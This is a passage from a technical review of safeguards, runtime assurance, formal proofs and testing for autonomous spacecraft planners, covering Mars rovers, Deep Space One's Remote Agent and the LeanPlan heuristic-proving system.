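| Learned ranking | 72.5% | 20.4% | 283 | 7.1% |
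| Learned, stopping at the first safe path | 69.3% | 19.5% | 90 | 6.5% |
| As above, with 4,050 paths | 73.9% | 17.6% | 142 | 10.3% |
| As above, with 1,694 paths extended to nine metres | 59.9% | 19.1% | 164 | 15.6% |
| As above, with arcs of mixed length (2022) | 78.8% | 17.6% | 317 | 12.6% |

The learned ranking alone raised the success rate from 69.9 to 72.5 percent, which is within the margin of error. Its main benefit was to reduce the number of checks needed, so the researchers could include more paths to choose from. Planning further ahead made the results worse, perhaps because the cameras measure distant ground less accurately and the wheels slip more over a longer path.

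No trial in either study failed because the rover broke a safety limit. This was also true of the original ranking and of a hand-written alternative that reached the goal slightly less often, at 67.1 percent. So the result is evidence that the separate check works, but it provides little evidence about whether the network is trustworthy.

The time savings are less certain. Abcouwer and colleagues counted only ACE checks, not the time needed to run the network. Daftry and colleagues estimated that fewer checks would save 3.4 seconds per planning cycle on a processor like the rover's. Their network took 0.125 seconds, but they timed it on a newer Nvidia chip, used to represent future space computers.

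They also rebuilt the terrain of two real Perseverance drives and simulated both rankings on it. The learned ranking reduced the average number of checks from 284 to 43 on one drive and from 271 to 28 on the other, although the network had trained only on artificial terrain. But both drives crossed benign ground, and ENav had already completed them on Mars without help.

The learned ranking seems to have stayed in simulation. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 2025, Perseverance had driven about 32 of its 42 kilometres in the mode in which ENav steers around hazards. The paper describes changes to ENav's command sequences, limits and flight software since 2024, but mentions no learned ranking.

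### Layers and safe places to wait

A single check can fail, so Earth Observing One had several. Chien lists five layers that could each enforce the same flight rules: operating procedures, the planner, the executive, the basic flight software and the hardware.

For example, several layers guarded against sunlight entering an instrument. If a bad plan got past the operators and the planner's rule against turning with a cover open, the executive would block the turn. Below the executive, the flight software would abort any movement that pointed an instrument at the Sun, whether the command came from the planner or from the ground. To prevent overheating, the executive backed up the planner's time limit by timing the instrument and switching it off if it stayed on too long.

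The flight software could also put the satellite into a safe condition. If power ran dangerously low, it would shut down non-essential equipment and turn the satellite to collect as much sunlight as possible. But Chien and colleagues call this protection "not foolproof", and did not want the planner to rely on it. A software bridge between the executive and the flight software could block all commands from the new software or shut the new software down.

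The Remote Agent had an idle state, in which Deep Space One could wait safely for a new plan. If a plan failed and the executive could not recover, the executive stopped the plan, put the spacecraft into the idle state and requested another plan from the planner. If the planner then took too long, the mission lost observing time but the spacecraft remained safe. The idle state also made testing easier, because a new plan could start from a known condition instead of the state the failed plan had left.

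This arrangement relied on a working executive, the part of the software that was supposed to bring the spacecraft to an idle state. The deadlock of May 1999 occurred in the executive itself.

### Types of runtime assurance

ACE checks a path before the rover drives it. Runtime assurance extends this idea to the whole period of operation by having a separate, simpler mechanism check or replace an autonomous system's actions. Much of this work builds on the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. Simplex pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified backup. A decision module switches to the backup when the system nears the edge of its safe range.

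Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, a team based mainly at the Aerospace Corporation, classify damage-limiting mechanisms by how they detect trouble and how they respond to it. Their paper, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), calls these mechanisms guardrails.

An explicit monitor compares the current state with a written limit. A predictive monitor, which Hobbs and colleagues call implicit, projects the system's path forward and checks whether it will stay within the limits.

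Suppose the small rover starts its noon drive with 60 units of charge and runs into soft sand, which raises the energy needed for the two-hour drive from 45 units to 65. An explicit monitor that stops the drive at 12 units will act at about 13:29, leaving just enough charge for the night and none for other problems. At 12:30, a predictive monitor can detect that the rover has used 16 units instead of 11, project that the battery will be empty before 14:00 if the sand continues, and stop the drive with 44 units left. But if the sand ends after a few metres, the monitor will have stopped the drive unnecessarily.

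Once a monitor has found a problem, the guardrail can switch to another controller or filter the command. A switching guardrail replaces the command entirely. A filter changes it as little as possible. Suppose the small rover is driving towards a cliff that is d metres away, and its filter limits its speed v in metres per second to

v ≤ 0.02 × d.

Five metres from the edge, the limit is 10 cm per second, so a request for 4 cm per second passes unchanged. At one metre, the filter reduces the same request to 2 cm per second. The limit falls to zero at the edge, so the rover slows down as it approaches and never goes over. With several commands and constraints, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command u that satisfies the constraints and minimises ‖u − p‖², where p is the command the controller proposed.

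Guardrails also differ in what happens after they take over. A recovery guardrail handles only the immediate danger, for example by stopping the wheels. A fallback controller ("reversionary" in Hobbs and colleagues' terms) can continue the mission. On the small rover, it might follow a fixed timetable, skipping the drive but still sending the day's data to the orbiter.

Engineers cannot always choose freely between these types. A guardrail that has access only to the waypoints a planner requests cannot directly limit the force on a motor, so it has to reject some waypoints that would have been safe. A filter needs access to lower-level commands. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) points out that filters can also cause chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly back and forth.

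### A watchdog that predicts poor performance

A guardrail enforces a limit, but a learned controller can perform badly without crossing one. Hobbs and colleagues therefore tested a watchdog, a program that predicts how well a controller will perform. The controller, a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation, had to keep a small satellite's sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

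The watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model that uses the network's internal activity to estimate how likely the controller is to meet both requirements. It also produces an outlier score, which rises when the situation differs from the simulations used to build the model. The team fitted BetterNet to simulated data, then applied it to data from a test in orbit, where the controller behaved much as it had on the ground.

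The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds. At about 1,250 seconds the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement, though it stayed far enough from the Sun. If the fall had triggered an alarm at once, operators or a backup controller would have had nearly six minutes to respond.

This single case does not give a rate of false or missed alarms, and it may have been an easy one. The controller turned away from its target because the Sun was approaching, and ordinary orbital calculations can predict that. If the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the target direction, no orientation can keep a sensor both within 30 degrees of the target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. An unexpected fault would be a harder test. The outlier score stayed low throughout, as it should in a familiar situation, so the flight did not show whether it would rise in an unfamiliar one.

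Hobbs and colleagues leave the guardrails' results to a later paper, so their published flight data show a warning but not whether a guardrail would have intervened correctly.

### Where safeguards fall short

A check can fail if its model of the world is inaccurate. With perfect height maps, ACE's worst-case limits held throughout Otsu and colleagues' simulations. On a test rover called Athena, which built its maps from camera images, the measured tilt and clearance were within the limits in 98.74 percent of samples over 130 metres of driving. The worst error in clearance was 12 mm. When the researchers allowed for an extra 15 mm of uncertainty in ground height, all the samples fell within the limits. That margin matched the largest height errors of Athena's cameras, so a rover with different cameras would need its own error measurement.

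ENav's ranking and ACE also use the same height map. If a rock is missing from the map, the heuristic may favour a path over it and ACE may approve that path. A height map also does not show how firm the ground is. In autumn 2024, Perseverance's planners expected an easy climb up a slope called Summerland Trail, but the ground was much looser than it looked. The slip check ended several drives early when the wheels slipped beyond a set limit, catching a hazard that a check of the ground's shape could not.

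Copies of the same check do not protect against a shared error. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures in digital control systems is a software fault present in every identical copy. The usual defence is to build the copies differently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends the same for learned components, using different algorithms or sensors. Earth Observing One's layers were only partly independent. Many of the executive's checks came from the planner's model and would repeat its mistakes, but the flight software's protection was separate from that model.

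Runtime assurance also requires a safe fallback. A rover can usually stop where it is, but a lander descending to Mars cannot. Even when a backup controller exists, it works only from certain states. Jäger and colleagues note that a Simplex system has to switch while the backup can still recover, so it must switch early and often if the backup is proven to work from only a small range of states. Their solution is to prepare several backups and choose among them according to the situation, which lets the main controller operate in a wider range of states.

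Safeguards that are too cautious stop useful work. In Otsu and colleagues' simulations, a planner modelled on the one used by earlier Mars rovers reached its goal in 40 percent of trials on ground with 10 percent rock cover. That planner treated every rock as wider by the rover's radius, so the rover could never straddle one. With ACE, the success rate was at least 95 percent up to 15 percent rock cover, but fell sharply at 20 percent. A planner with perfect knowledge of collisions succeeded every time, so ACE's remaining failures came from its caution.

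Conservative limits sometimes kept the Perseverance rover from driving autonomously on Mars. Its navigation software, ENav, originally limited tilt to 16 degrees, based on how a test rover performed in pure sand. This worked for most of the first three years, but from 20 March to 24 May 2024 the rover could not drive autonomously because the ground was too steep or too rocky. Engineers later relaxed limits, including the one on tilt, after Monte Carlo studies indicated that the changes would not harm overall performance.

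The Perseverance rover tracks features in its images to measure how far it has moved, and it stops a drive if this fails too often. Late in 2024, it crossed ground so featureless that two drives stopped for this reason. For the next few days' driving, its operators turned off the standard check and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They judged this looser limit safe because the ground there had proved firm, and the design specifications showed that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. An over-cautious check on a language-model agent can likewise stop a task by blocking an action.

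Most runtime checks protect the vehicle but ignore its task, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper's framework also checks whether a command leaves enough of the remaining budget to reach later checkpoints. On the small rover, such a check would reject a long but safe detour that leaves no time to photograph the cliff before noon.

### Testing the safeguards before use

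Normal tests may never trigger a safeguard, so testers have to create the problems it is meant to handle. The simulator for the Earth Observing One satellite could change any of the satellite's parameters at a chosen time or point in an activity, even if the planner's model did not allow for the change. In 2003 the team was developing tests that used this ability to recreate the faults listed in its safety review.

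The executive also checked whether the planner's output obeyed its constraints, and the simulator checked the executive's commands. If the executive blocks a bad plan in one of these tests, the satellite is safe, but the team has still found a fault in the planner.

Each layer also needs its own tests. A working planner will never schedule a turn with an open cover, so testers who send commands only through the planner will not find out whether the executive would block one. They need to send the dangerous command straight to the executive, and then bypass the executive to test the flight software.

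Faults in a check's inputs matter as much as bad commands. When Otsu and colleagues tested ACE on a larger rover, the measured angles occasionally went outside ACE's limits. They then ran ACE in simulation with a perfect map, and the limits always held. When they added realistic camera errors, the angles went outside the limits about as often, and by about as much, as in the real tests. This suggested that map errors were a main cause and that adding a margin to the ground height could remedy the problem.

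Jäger and colleagues report that their system stayed safe when they injected faults, but some recent work still lacks such tests. Hobbs and colleagues describe how testers could add faulty sensors and actuators to tests on real satellite hardware, though they had not yet done so.

A useful test for the small rover would be to freeze its battery reading at 50 units during a drive. If the planner and the charge monitor both use that reading, neither will detect that the battery is running down. A second estimate, calculated from the current the motors draw, would reveal the fault as long as it does not depend on the same sensor.

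## Proving properties of heuristics and schedulers

Unlike a set of tests, a proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions. Chien's 2022 paper gives figures for the defects that remain after testing. The Space Shuttle's very thoroughly checked avionics software still had about 1 defect per 10,000 lines of code, and a broader survey of software found 14 per 10,000. At those rates, Perseverance's onboard planner, which has about 56,000 lines, would contain between 6 and 78 defects.

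Engineers can prove that a heuristic's cost estimate is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true lowest cost. They can also prove that a scheduler always terminates, put a bound on how long it takes, and show that a program is free of deadlocks.

### Admissibility from two simpler conditions

The search described earlier, which always extends the partial plan with the lowest score, is called A\*. It is guaranteed to find a lowest-cost plan only if the heuristic is admissible. Admissibility is hard to prove directly because the true cost from a state depends on every possible plan from there, so researchers usually prove two conditions that involve only single states and single actions.

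Let h(s) be the estimate in state s, and let action a cost c(a) and lead from s to s'. The estimate is goal-aware if

h(s) = 0 in every goal state,

and consistent if

h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s') for every action.

Consistency means that no action can lower the estimate by more than the action costs. Now take any plan with actions a₁ to aₙ that leads from s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to a goal state sₙ. Applying the consistency condition once per action gives

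h(s₀) ≤ c(a₁) + h(s₁) ≤ c(a₁) + c(a₂) + h(s₂) ≤ … ≤ c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ) + h(sₙ).

The last term is zero because sₙ is a goal, so h(s₀) is at most the cost of the plan. This holds for every plan, including the cheapest, so the estimate is admissible.

For the small rover, a simple estimate adds up the least energy that each unplaced activity could use: 10 units for the photograph, 20 for the soil measurement and 45 for the drive. When nothing is left to place, the estimate is zero. Placing an activity lowers the estimate by that activity's minimum and uses at least that much energy, so both conditions hold. The earlier estimate, which assumed 60 units for any unplaced drive, was not consistent because placing the drive at noon lowered the estimate by 60 units but used only 45.

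The proof assumes that the drive never needs less than 45 units. On an unusually warm day it might need only 40, which would make the estimate too high. A careful engineer would have the rover check its energy table for entries below 45 before using the heuristic.

### Heuristics that come with a proof

Human experts have usually had to design a specialised heuristic for each kind of planning problem. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had a language model design the heuristics and required it to prove that each one was admissible. Their system, also called LeanPlan, handles one domain at a time, where a domain is a family of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions, such as moving passengers by lift. The model writes the heuristic and the proof in Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every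 step of the proof.

A fixed translator converts the PDDL description of the domain into Lean. A coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then receives the translation, a set of training tasks and a library of general proofs. The agent writes a heuristic, proves that the heuristic is goal-aware and consistent, and lists the assumptions behind the proof. It also runs the planner on the training tasks and revises the heuristic until it judges that it can't improve it further. On average, this took 70 minutes and cost about $17 per domain, and the agent tried about ten versions.

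LeanPlan ignores the agent's report of success and uses a separate program to rebuild the files, rejecting them if they introduce new axioms or use commands that skip part of a proof. LeanPlan also tests performance, because an estimate that is always zero is admissible but gives the search no guidance. To be accepted, the heuristic must solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading planner that finds optimal plans, and examine fewer states in total on the tasks that both solve.

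The lift domain shows what the agent produces. Moving between any two floors counts as one action, as does one passenger boarding or leaving. The generated heuristic is

h = 2|W| + |R| + |F|,

where |W| is the number of passengers still waiting and |R| is the number riding. |F| is the number of different floors that the lift still has to visit, either to pick somebody up or to drop somebody off, leaving out the floor where it is now.

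Suppose the lift is at floor 1 with one passenger aboard, two others are waiting at floors 2 and 3, and all three are going to floor 5. The estimate is 4 + 1 + 3 = 8, and the best plan has eight actions:

| Action | Waiting | Riding | Floors to visit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at floor 1 | 2 | 1 | 2, 3, 5 | 8 |
| Move to floor 2 | 2 | 1 | 3, 5 | 7 |
| Passenger boards | 1 | 2 | 3, 5 | 6 |
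| Move to floor 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Passenger boards | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Move to floor 5 | 0 | 3 | none | 3 |
| Three passengers leave, one at a time | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The estimate can also be too low. If one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3 and another from 3 to 2, a lift starting at floor 1 needs seven actions, because it must visit one of the floors twice. The heuristic counts each floor only once, so it estimates six.

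The estimate never exceeds the true cost of reaching the goal, because it is zero at the goal and no action lowers it by more than the action's cost of one. A move reaches at most one floor on the list, so it lowers the estimate by at most one. Boarding lowers it by one, since a waiting passenger counts for two and a riding passenger counts for one. Leaving also lowers it by one, since it removes a riding passenger. Neither boarding nor leaving shortens the list of floors, because the lift's current floor is not on it.

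Testing could easily miss a small mistake here. Suppose the heuristic counted a floor once for every passenger who needed it. Its values would change only on tasks where passengers share a floor, so tests without such tasks would not reveal the error. In the example, it would give 10, which is more than the true cost. A proof attempt would fail at the move to floor 5, because that move costs one but lowers the estimate by three.

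The correct proof also needs assumptions that PDDL does not enforce, such as that each passenger has only one destination and that the lift is not on two floors at once. The agent writes these assumptions as yes-or-no checks, which Pereira and colleagues call a certificate. LeanPlan runs the checks on each new task and does not use the heuristic if any check fails. In one published training task about robots painting floor tiles, the checks found a tile listed as both clear and occupied by a robot, so a second robot could have moved onto it. The benchmark's organisers have since corrected the task.

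Checking a result can also replace a difficult proof. Several heuristics use tables of distances, which a separate search computes at the start of each task. LeanPlan checks each finished table instead of proving that the search is correct. The table must have the properties the proof needs, for example that one move never shortens a distance by more than one. If a table fails, the planner replaces it with zeros, which make the heuristic less informative but can't make it overestimate.

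### How well the proved heuristics work

The agent produced an accepted heuristic and proof for all thirteen domains in the study. Ten came from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The researchers created the other three and did not publish them before the experiments, so the model could not have seen them in public training data. Each planner had five minutes of processor time per task:

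| Test tasks | LeanPlan without guidance | Scorpion | LeanPlan with generated heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten competition domains (900 tasks) | 154 | 221 | 281 |
| Three new domains (270 tasks) | 8 | 51 | 67 |
| Total (1,170 tasks) | 162 | 272 | 348 |

Scorpion was a strong baseline because the researchers used the settings that had worked best for it in earlier runs on the test tasks. But much of LeanPlan's lead comes from one domain, Spanner, where LeanPlan solved 72 tasks and Scorpion solved 30. Without Spanner, LeanPlan solved 209 competition tasks and Scorpion solved 191. Scorpion solved more tasks than LeanPlan in four of the ten competition domains and in one of the new domains.

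In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, picking up spanners to tighten the gate's nuts. Each spanner works only once. The heuristic adds the number of loose nuts, the number of spanners still to collect and the distance to the gate. With three loose nuts, one spanner in hand and four steps to go, it gives 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. If only one more spanner lies ahead, the worker will arrive with two spanners for three nuts, so the search drops that branch at once. A general-purpose planner may explore many such branches.

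The heuristics also worked on some tasks much larger than those the agent had practised on. Of 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13. The proof still holds for the 542 tasks LeanPlan didn't solve, but a guarantee of an optimal plan doesn't help if the search runs out of time.

The assumptions can exclude tasks that people care about. In Cisterns, a new domain about moving water between tanks, the agent chose assumptions that held for every training task. Three test tasks violated them, so the certificate did not cover those tasks, although Scorpion solved one of them.

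LeanPlan handles only problems in which every action costs the same, so it could not minimise the small rover's energy use. The study also ran a single model once per domain, so it does not show how often another attempt would succeed. Some parts of the system have no proof of their own, including the kernel, the Lean compiler, the program that reads PDDL files and the Lean definitions of what PDDL means. If those definitions contain a mistake, a valid proof could establish something other than the intended property.

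The proofs also don't establish that a discarded state has no plan. Lean's heuristics return whole numbers, so LeanPlan uses 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, in place of infinity. The proof therefore shows only that a discarded state has no plan with a cost below 2⁴⁰. For this reason, when a search fails, LeanPlan reports only that it found no plan.

### Selecting heuristics by their results

It takes less work to generate many heuristics and keep the one that does best on training tasks. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models for 25 Python heuristics for each of eight competition domains. They did not ask for admissible heuristics. They ran each heuristic on the training tasks and kept the one that solved the most, using speed to break ties.

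The planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks with heuristics that DeepSeek R1 wrote, compared with 243 with a standard general-purpose heuristic. DeepSeek R1's 200 heuristics cost about $6 in total, but 8.5 percent of them crashed on every training task.

A bad heuristic can't make the plans invalid, because the search still enforces the domain model. But it may make them longer than necessary, and the user won't know by how much.

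In the lift domain, this method solved all 90 test tasks, while LeanPlan solved 37. The time limits differed (30 minutes against five), and finding any plan is much easier than finding an optimal one and proving it optimal. A rover team that needs a workable plan by morning may reasonably prefer the unproved heuristic. The proof is more valuable when a wasteful plan would have serious consequences, or when someone needs to know whether a task can be done within a budget.

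Statistical bounds offer a weaker guarantee than a proof. They limit how often, or by how much, a learned heuristic is likely to overestimate on new cases that resemble the training data. Pereira and colleagues discuss work by Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), who studied such bounds for neural networks trained to be nearly admissible. These networks can still overestimate, so A\* may return a suboptimal plan.

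Suppose a statistical bound shows that a heuristic gives too high an estimate for at most one state in a thousand. A search that examines a million states could still encounter a thousand overestimates, and one on the path to the best plan may be enough to make the search miss that plan. The states a search examines are also a biased sample, because the heuristic determines which ones are examined. Still, a statistical bound may be the best evidence available for a neural network too complicated to analyze in detail.

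A third approach builds the guarantee into the method. Phung and colleagues (2026) have a language model choose ways to simplify a planning task. Standard techniques then turn those simplifications into heuristics that can't overestimate, so a poor choice by the model only makes the search slower.

### Termination and running time on Perseverance

A proof that a program finishes may not give a useful limit on how long it will take. LeanPlan's library includes a proof that its search will finish if allowed more than N(N + 1) + 1 iterations, where N is the number of possible states. A task described by 30 true-or-false facts has about a billion possible states, so at a million iterations a second, reaching that bound would take more than 36,000 years. Most successful searches need only a tiny fraction of that time, but the bound is too large for a rover's scheduler to use.

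Perseverance's planner runs on a 133 MHz processor that it shares with about 90 other software tasks. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, estimate that the scheduler takes less than 30 seconds to run, with 60 seconds as the hard estimate. A slow scheduler can reclaim less of the time that earlier activities saved, because activities due to start while it is still running cannot be moved.

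The Remote Agent's planner could run out of time when it had to backtrack. In early 1999, its team received 22 requests to change the planner. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the vast majority concerned cases where a correctly working planner could not find a plan within its time limit.

Perseverance's scheduler never backtracks, which makes termination much easier to prove. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, describes the steps in a 2022 presentation. For each activity, the scheduler finds the times that the rover's data storage and other resources allow, adds any heating, and then looks for times with enough energy and schedules the rover to be awake. It then moves on to the next activity. The list of activities is finite, so the scheduler must finish as long as each of these steps does. Chien explains that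 the team showed this by checking that the size of the input limits the amount of work in each part.

One part did not meet this condition at first. The rover has to heat some of its devices before using them, and the heating time depends on when the heating starts. An early design used root-finding, which repeatedly improves a guess until it is close enough, but this process can run forever.

Suppose the small rover has to warm its camera for an 18:00 photograph. Heating takes 20 minutes if it starts before 17:30, and 40 minutes if it starts later, when the air is colder. A simple root-finding method might first try a start at 17:40. Heating would then take 40 minutes, so the method moves the start to 17:20. At 17:20 heating takes 20 minutes, so the method moves the start back to 17:40. It will alternate between these two times forever, because no start time makes the camera ready at exactly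 18:00.

The team replaced root-finding with an inverted preheat table. An ordinary preheat table lists how long heating takes for each start time. The inverted table lists when heating has to start for each time a device must be ready. On the small rover, the entry for 18:00 might be 17:20, with the heater keeping the camera warm for the last 20 minutes. This uses a little more energy, but a single lookup always ends and takes about the same time.

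The team also wrote a formula for the number of steps that the scheduler takes. If n is the number of activities and p is the number of preheats, the fastest-growing part of the formula simplifies to

(8 + 128(1 + p)³) × n³.

Doubling the number of activities therefore multiplies this part by eight. Going from one preheat to two multiplies it by about 3.4, so heating makes scheduling harder as well as using the rover's energy.

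According to Chien, the formula showed that most of the computation went into tracking quantities that build up or drain over time. He says this tracking takes computation proportional to n², presumably for each activity placed, which would explain the n³ in the total. A more complicated algorithm could reduce the n² to n. This let the engineers see which part to improve if the scheduler proved too slow, and which improvements would make little difference.

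JPL classes this analysis as an informal method because people made the argument and no proof checker verified it. Converting a formula for the number of steps into seconds also requires measurements. The team built a second model that predicted running time from features such as the number of activities and the length of the previous run. This model could have shortened the period in which activities could not be changed, but the engineers judged that the benefit did not justify the extra software and the work of verifying it, so the rover uses a fixed period.

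Analysis can also show what a scheduler fails to guarantee. *Validation of Flight and Ground Autonomous Scheduling* (Chien, Agrawal and Chi, 2019) examines Probe, the method Perseverance uses to decide when to wake and sleep. It finds that Probe is sound, meaning its schedules obey the constraints, but not complete. Probe can place an activity in a period when the rover is already awake or create a separate period, but it doesn't consider extending an existing one.

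Suppose the small rover is awake until 11:00, takes 10 minutes to shut down and needs 5 to wake up. An activity that must start at 11:05 would fit if the rover stayed awake. A separate waking period could not begin until 11:15, so Probe would leave the activity out.

The researchers compared Probe with a complete method that, unlike Probe, considered extensions. The complete method did slightly better when they compared single placements from the same starting schedule, and when they raised the wake-up and shutdown times from 5 and 10 minutes to 30 and 60. In realistic full schedules the two performed about equally, which supported choosing Probe, the simpler method.

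### Model checking the Remote Agent

Deadlocks are difficult to find by testing because they depend on timing. The Remote Agent's executive ran several tasks at once by switching between them. Two tasks with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and testers have little control over which order occurs. A model checker is a program that can explore all the orders, because many of them pass through the same states. If the two tasks share no data, there are only 121 states, one for each combination of steps completed.

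In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe applying the SPIN model checker to part of the executive in 1997. Tasks in the executive could lock a condition they needed, such as "the camera is on", so that no other task would change it. If the condition failed anyway, a monitoring program was supposed to interrupt every task that relied on it.

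The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model that covered little except these locks. This took about twelve person-weeks, but SPIN then needed no more than 20 seconds for a typical check. They checked that every task released its locks before ending and that tasks always stopped if a condition they relied on failed. They found five errors, four of which depended on the order in which tasks ran, while the fifth only made some code run twice. The executive's programmers thought testing would probably not have found these errors.

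One of the errors was in the monitoring program, which slept until something changed:

1. The monitor checks the locks and finds no problem.
2. It looks at a counter of recent events, sees nothing new and decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, the camera fails, and a signal increases the counter.
4. The monitor goes to sleep without noticing the signal.

The error appears only if the failure comes in the brief gap between the decision and the sleep. The researchers suggested making the two steps a critical section, a piece of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

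Two years later, the same kind of error caused the deadlock of 18 May 1999. The first sign was that the Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine on schedule. One task in the executive had missed a signal from another in the gap between checking for it and starting to wait, which left each task waiting for the other. The deadlock had never occurred in thousands of runs on the ground, including more than 300 hours of system-level testing.

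The 1997 SPIN check could not have caught the error, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check ended, in a part of the executive it did not cover. The check was a trial of the technique, and the researchers were not asked to extend it to the whole executive and lacked the resources to do so. Their result was valid for the code they had modelled, but nobody applied its lesson to the new code.

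The Remote Agent's team found the cause on the day of the failure and wrote a correction. The mission's managers decided not to send it because it had had too little testing, and they trusted it less than a known fault that seemed very unlikely to cause a second deadlock. The team prepared a procedure for continuing if the deadlock returned. On the Friday, the Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the faulty code still in place and completed its remaining objectives.

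That same Friday, Havelund and colleagues began testing whether model checking could have found the error. They received the source code but not the location of the fault. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others received these lines on Saturday without being told what looked wrong, and by Sunday morning they had found the deadlock with a model checker. Once they had focused on the right fragment, reducing it to a small model took about two hours.

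The exercise was easier than a check before launch would have been, because the researchers already knew that the code contained a serious error involving communication between a planner process and an executive process. Several of them also recognised the pattern from 1997. Model checking confirmed their suspicion in a weekend, but checking the entire executive without these clues would have taken much longer.

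Their model also simplified the program in a way they had not proved safe. The real event counter could grow without limit, which would have given the model checker too many states to explore, so the model's counter went 0, 1, 2 and then back to 0. After exactly three new events it would look unchanged, and the check could report a missed signal that the real program would have noticed. The researchers later built a tool that replaces such counters with true-or-false statements, such as "the task's count equals the event's count". It uses an automatic logic checker to ensure that the simplified program can still do everything the original could.

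The 1997 team translated the executive by hand and acknowledged that errors in the original might have disappeared in the translation. LeanPlan avoids this risk because its proof is about the heuristic code that the planner runs.

### Why proofs remain rare in flight software

In 2022, Chien reviewed software from the Remote Agent to Perseverance and found that teams had validated it mostly through testing and human review. With a few exceptions, the only formal methods they used were static analysers, which search code for common faults without running it. One exception was the Curiosity rover, whose engineers used SPIN to look for timing errors in critical code. Chien identifies four obstacles.

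A proof needs exact descriptions of the software, its behavior and the property to prove. The specification problem is that these descriptions take a great deal of work to write, and any of them can be wrong, as with the mistranslated requirements discussed earlier. LeanPlan's users face less of this problem because admissibility means the same thing in every domain, whereas a requirement such as "keep the instrument out of sunlight" has to be worked out for each spacecraft.

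The representation problem arises because space missions combine different kinds of quantities. A rover's plan may include positions and pointing directions, energy that changes continuously, switches that are on or off, and times that range from seconds to days. Many proof tools can handle one of these but not all together. The lift domain has only on-or-off facts, which is partly why its proof is so short.

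Model checking becomes intractable as the number of states grows. A model checker that explores only some of the states can still find errors, often faster than ordinary tests, but it cannot show that none remain. Faster computers help only to a limited extent, because adding a single true-or-false fact to a model can double the number of states.

Few people have the expertise to do this work well. Chien notes that world-class specialists carried out the analysis for Curiosity. This shortage of expertise is the obstacle that has changed most since he wrote. In LeanPlan, a language model constructed thirteen sets of proofs without human help, each for the price of a meal. People still had to design the framework and decide what the model should prove, and LeanPlan's domains are far simpler than a rover's.

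A proof that takes less effort still covers only the conditions included in its model. During the six-hour scenario on Deep Space One, an error in supporting software kept the Remote Agent from receiving confirmation that the ion engine had changed state. The agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence, but its record of the spacecraft's state was no longer accurate. The mismatch turned out to be harmless, but a proof that the executive could not deadlock would not have prevented it.

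The small rover's heuristic has the same limit. On the soft sand described earlier, the noon drive needs more than the estimated 45 units, so the estimate is still admissible. But A\* would return a plan that drains the battery before the drive ends, because the energy table doesn't account for the sand.

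## Choosing test cases from billions of possible inputs

Engineers have to test whatever they cannot prove, and they can test only a small sample of a planner's possible inputs. The Remote Agent's testers had about 30 billion combinations to choose from but ran fewer than 300 in each round.

People's time, not computing power, limited the testing. A round of testing took nearly six work-weeks, but running the tests took about half a day. More than half the effort went into updating the tests and tools after changes to the planner's inputs. Most of the rest went into working out why tests had failed, since a single bug could cause many failures or each failure could have a different cause.

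Smith and colleagues report 289 tests, but their tables add up to 267: 119 "all-values" tests, 126 "all-pairs" tests and 22 tests of the planner's interfaces. The difference is also 22, so they may have counted the interface tests twice.

### Changing one value at a time

The planner's twenty parameters described its goals, the spacecraft's starting state, the timing and the planner's own settings. These are some of them:

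| Parameter | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Start time of the plan | 10 different times |
| Camera switch at the start | ready, off |
| Direction the spacecraft faces at the start | Earth, an imaging target, the direction for thrust |
| Imaging targets in each observing window | 2, 20 |
| Ion engine goals | 6 different sets |
| Time needed for a turn | 6 durations |
| Seed for the planner's random choices | 3 seeds |

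An engineer who knew the spacecraft chose values that seemed likely to lie at important boundaries. Where the engineer had no intuition about which values to choose, they used a high, a middle and a low value.

The all-values set starts from a baseline, a set of inputs that is known to produce a valid plan. Each further test changes one parameter to a new value and leaves the others alone. If parameter i has vᵢ values, the number of tests is

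1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1).

For the Remote Agent's twenty parameters, this gives 54 tests. The actual set had 119 because some combinations were impossible, and the testers avoided them by generating a separate set for each of three groups of constraints.

A failure in this set is easy to diagnose because only one value differs from a case that works. But the set can't reveal a bug that appears only when two parameters differ from the baseline at the same time.

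### Testing every pair of values

An all-pairs set includes every combination of values for every two parameters. Suppose the small rover's testers want to vary four conditions, each with three values. Testing every combination would take 81 tests, but nine are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | Morning | Shadow reaches the cliff | Orbiter passes | Images already stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
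| 1 | cold | 11:00 | 14:00 | 0 |
| 2 | cold | 12:00 | 15:00 | 39 |
| 3 | cold | 13:00 | 16:00 | 20 |
| 4 | normal | 11:00 | 15:00 | 20 |
| 5 | normal | 12:00 | 16:00 | 0 |
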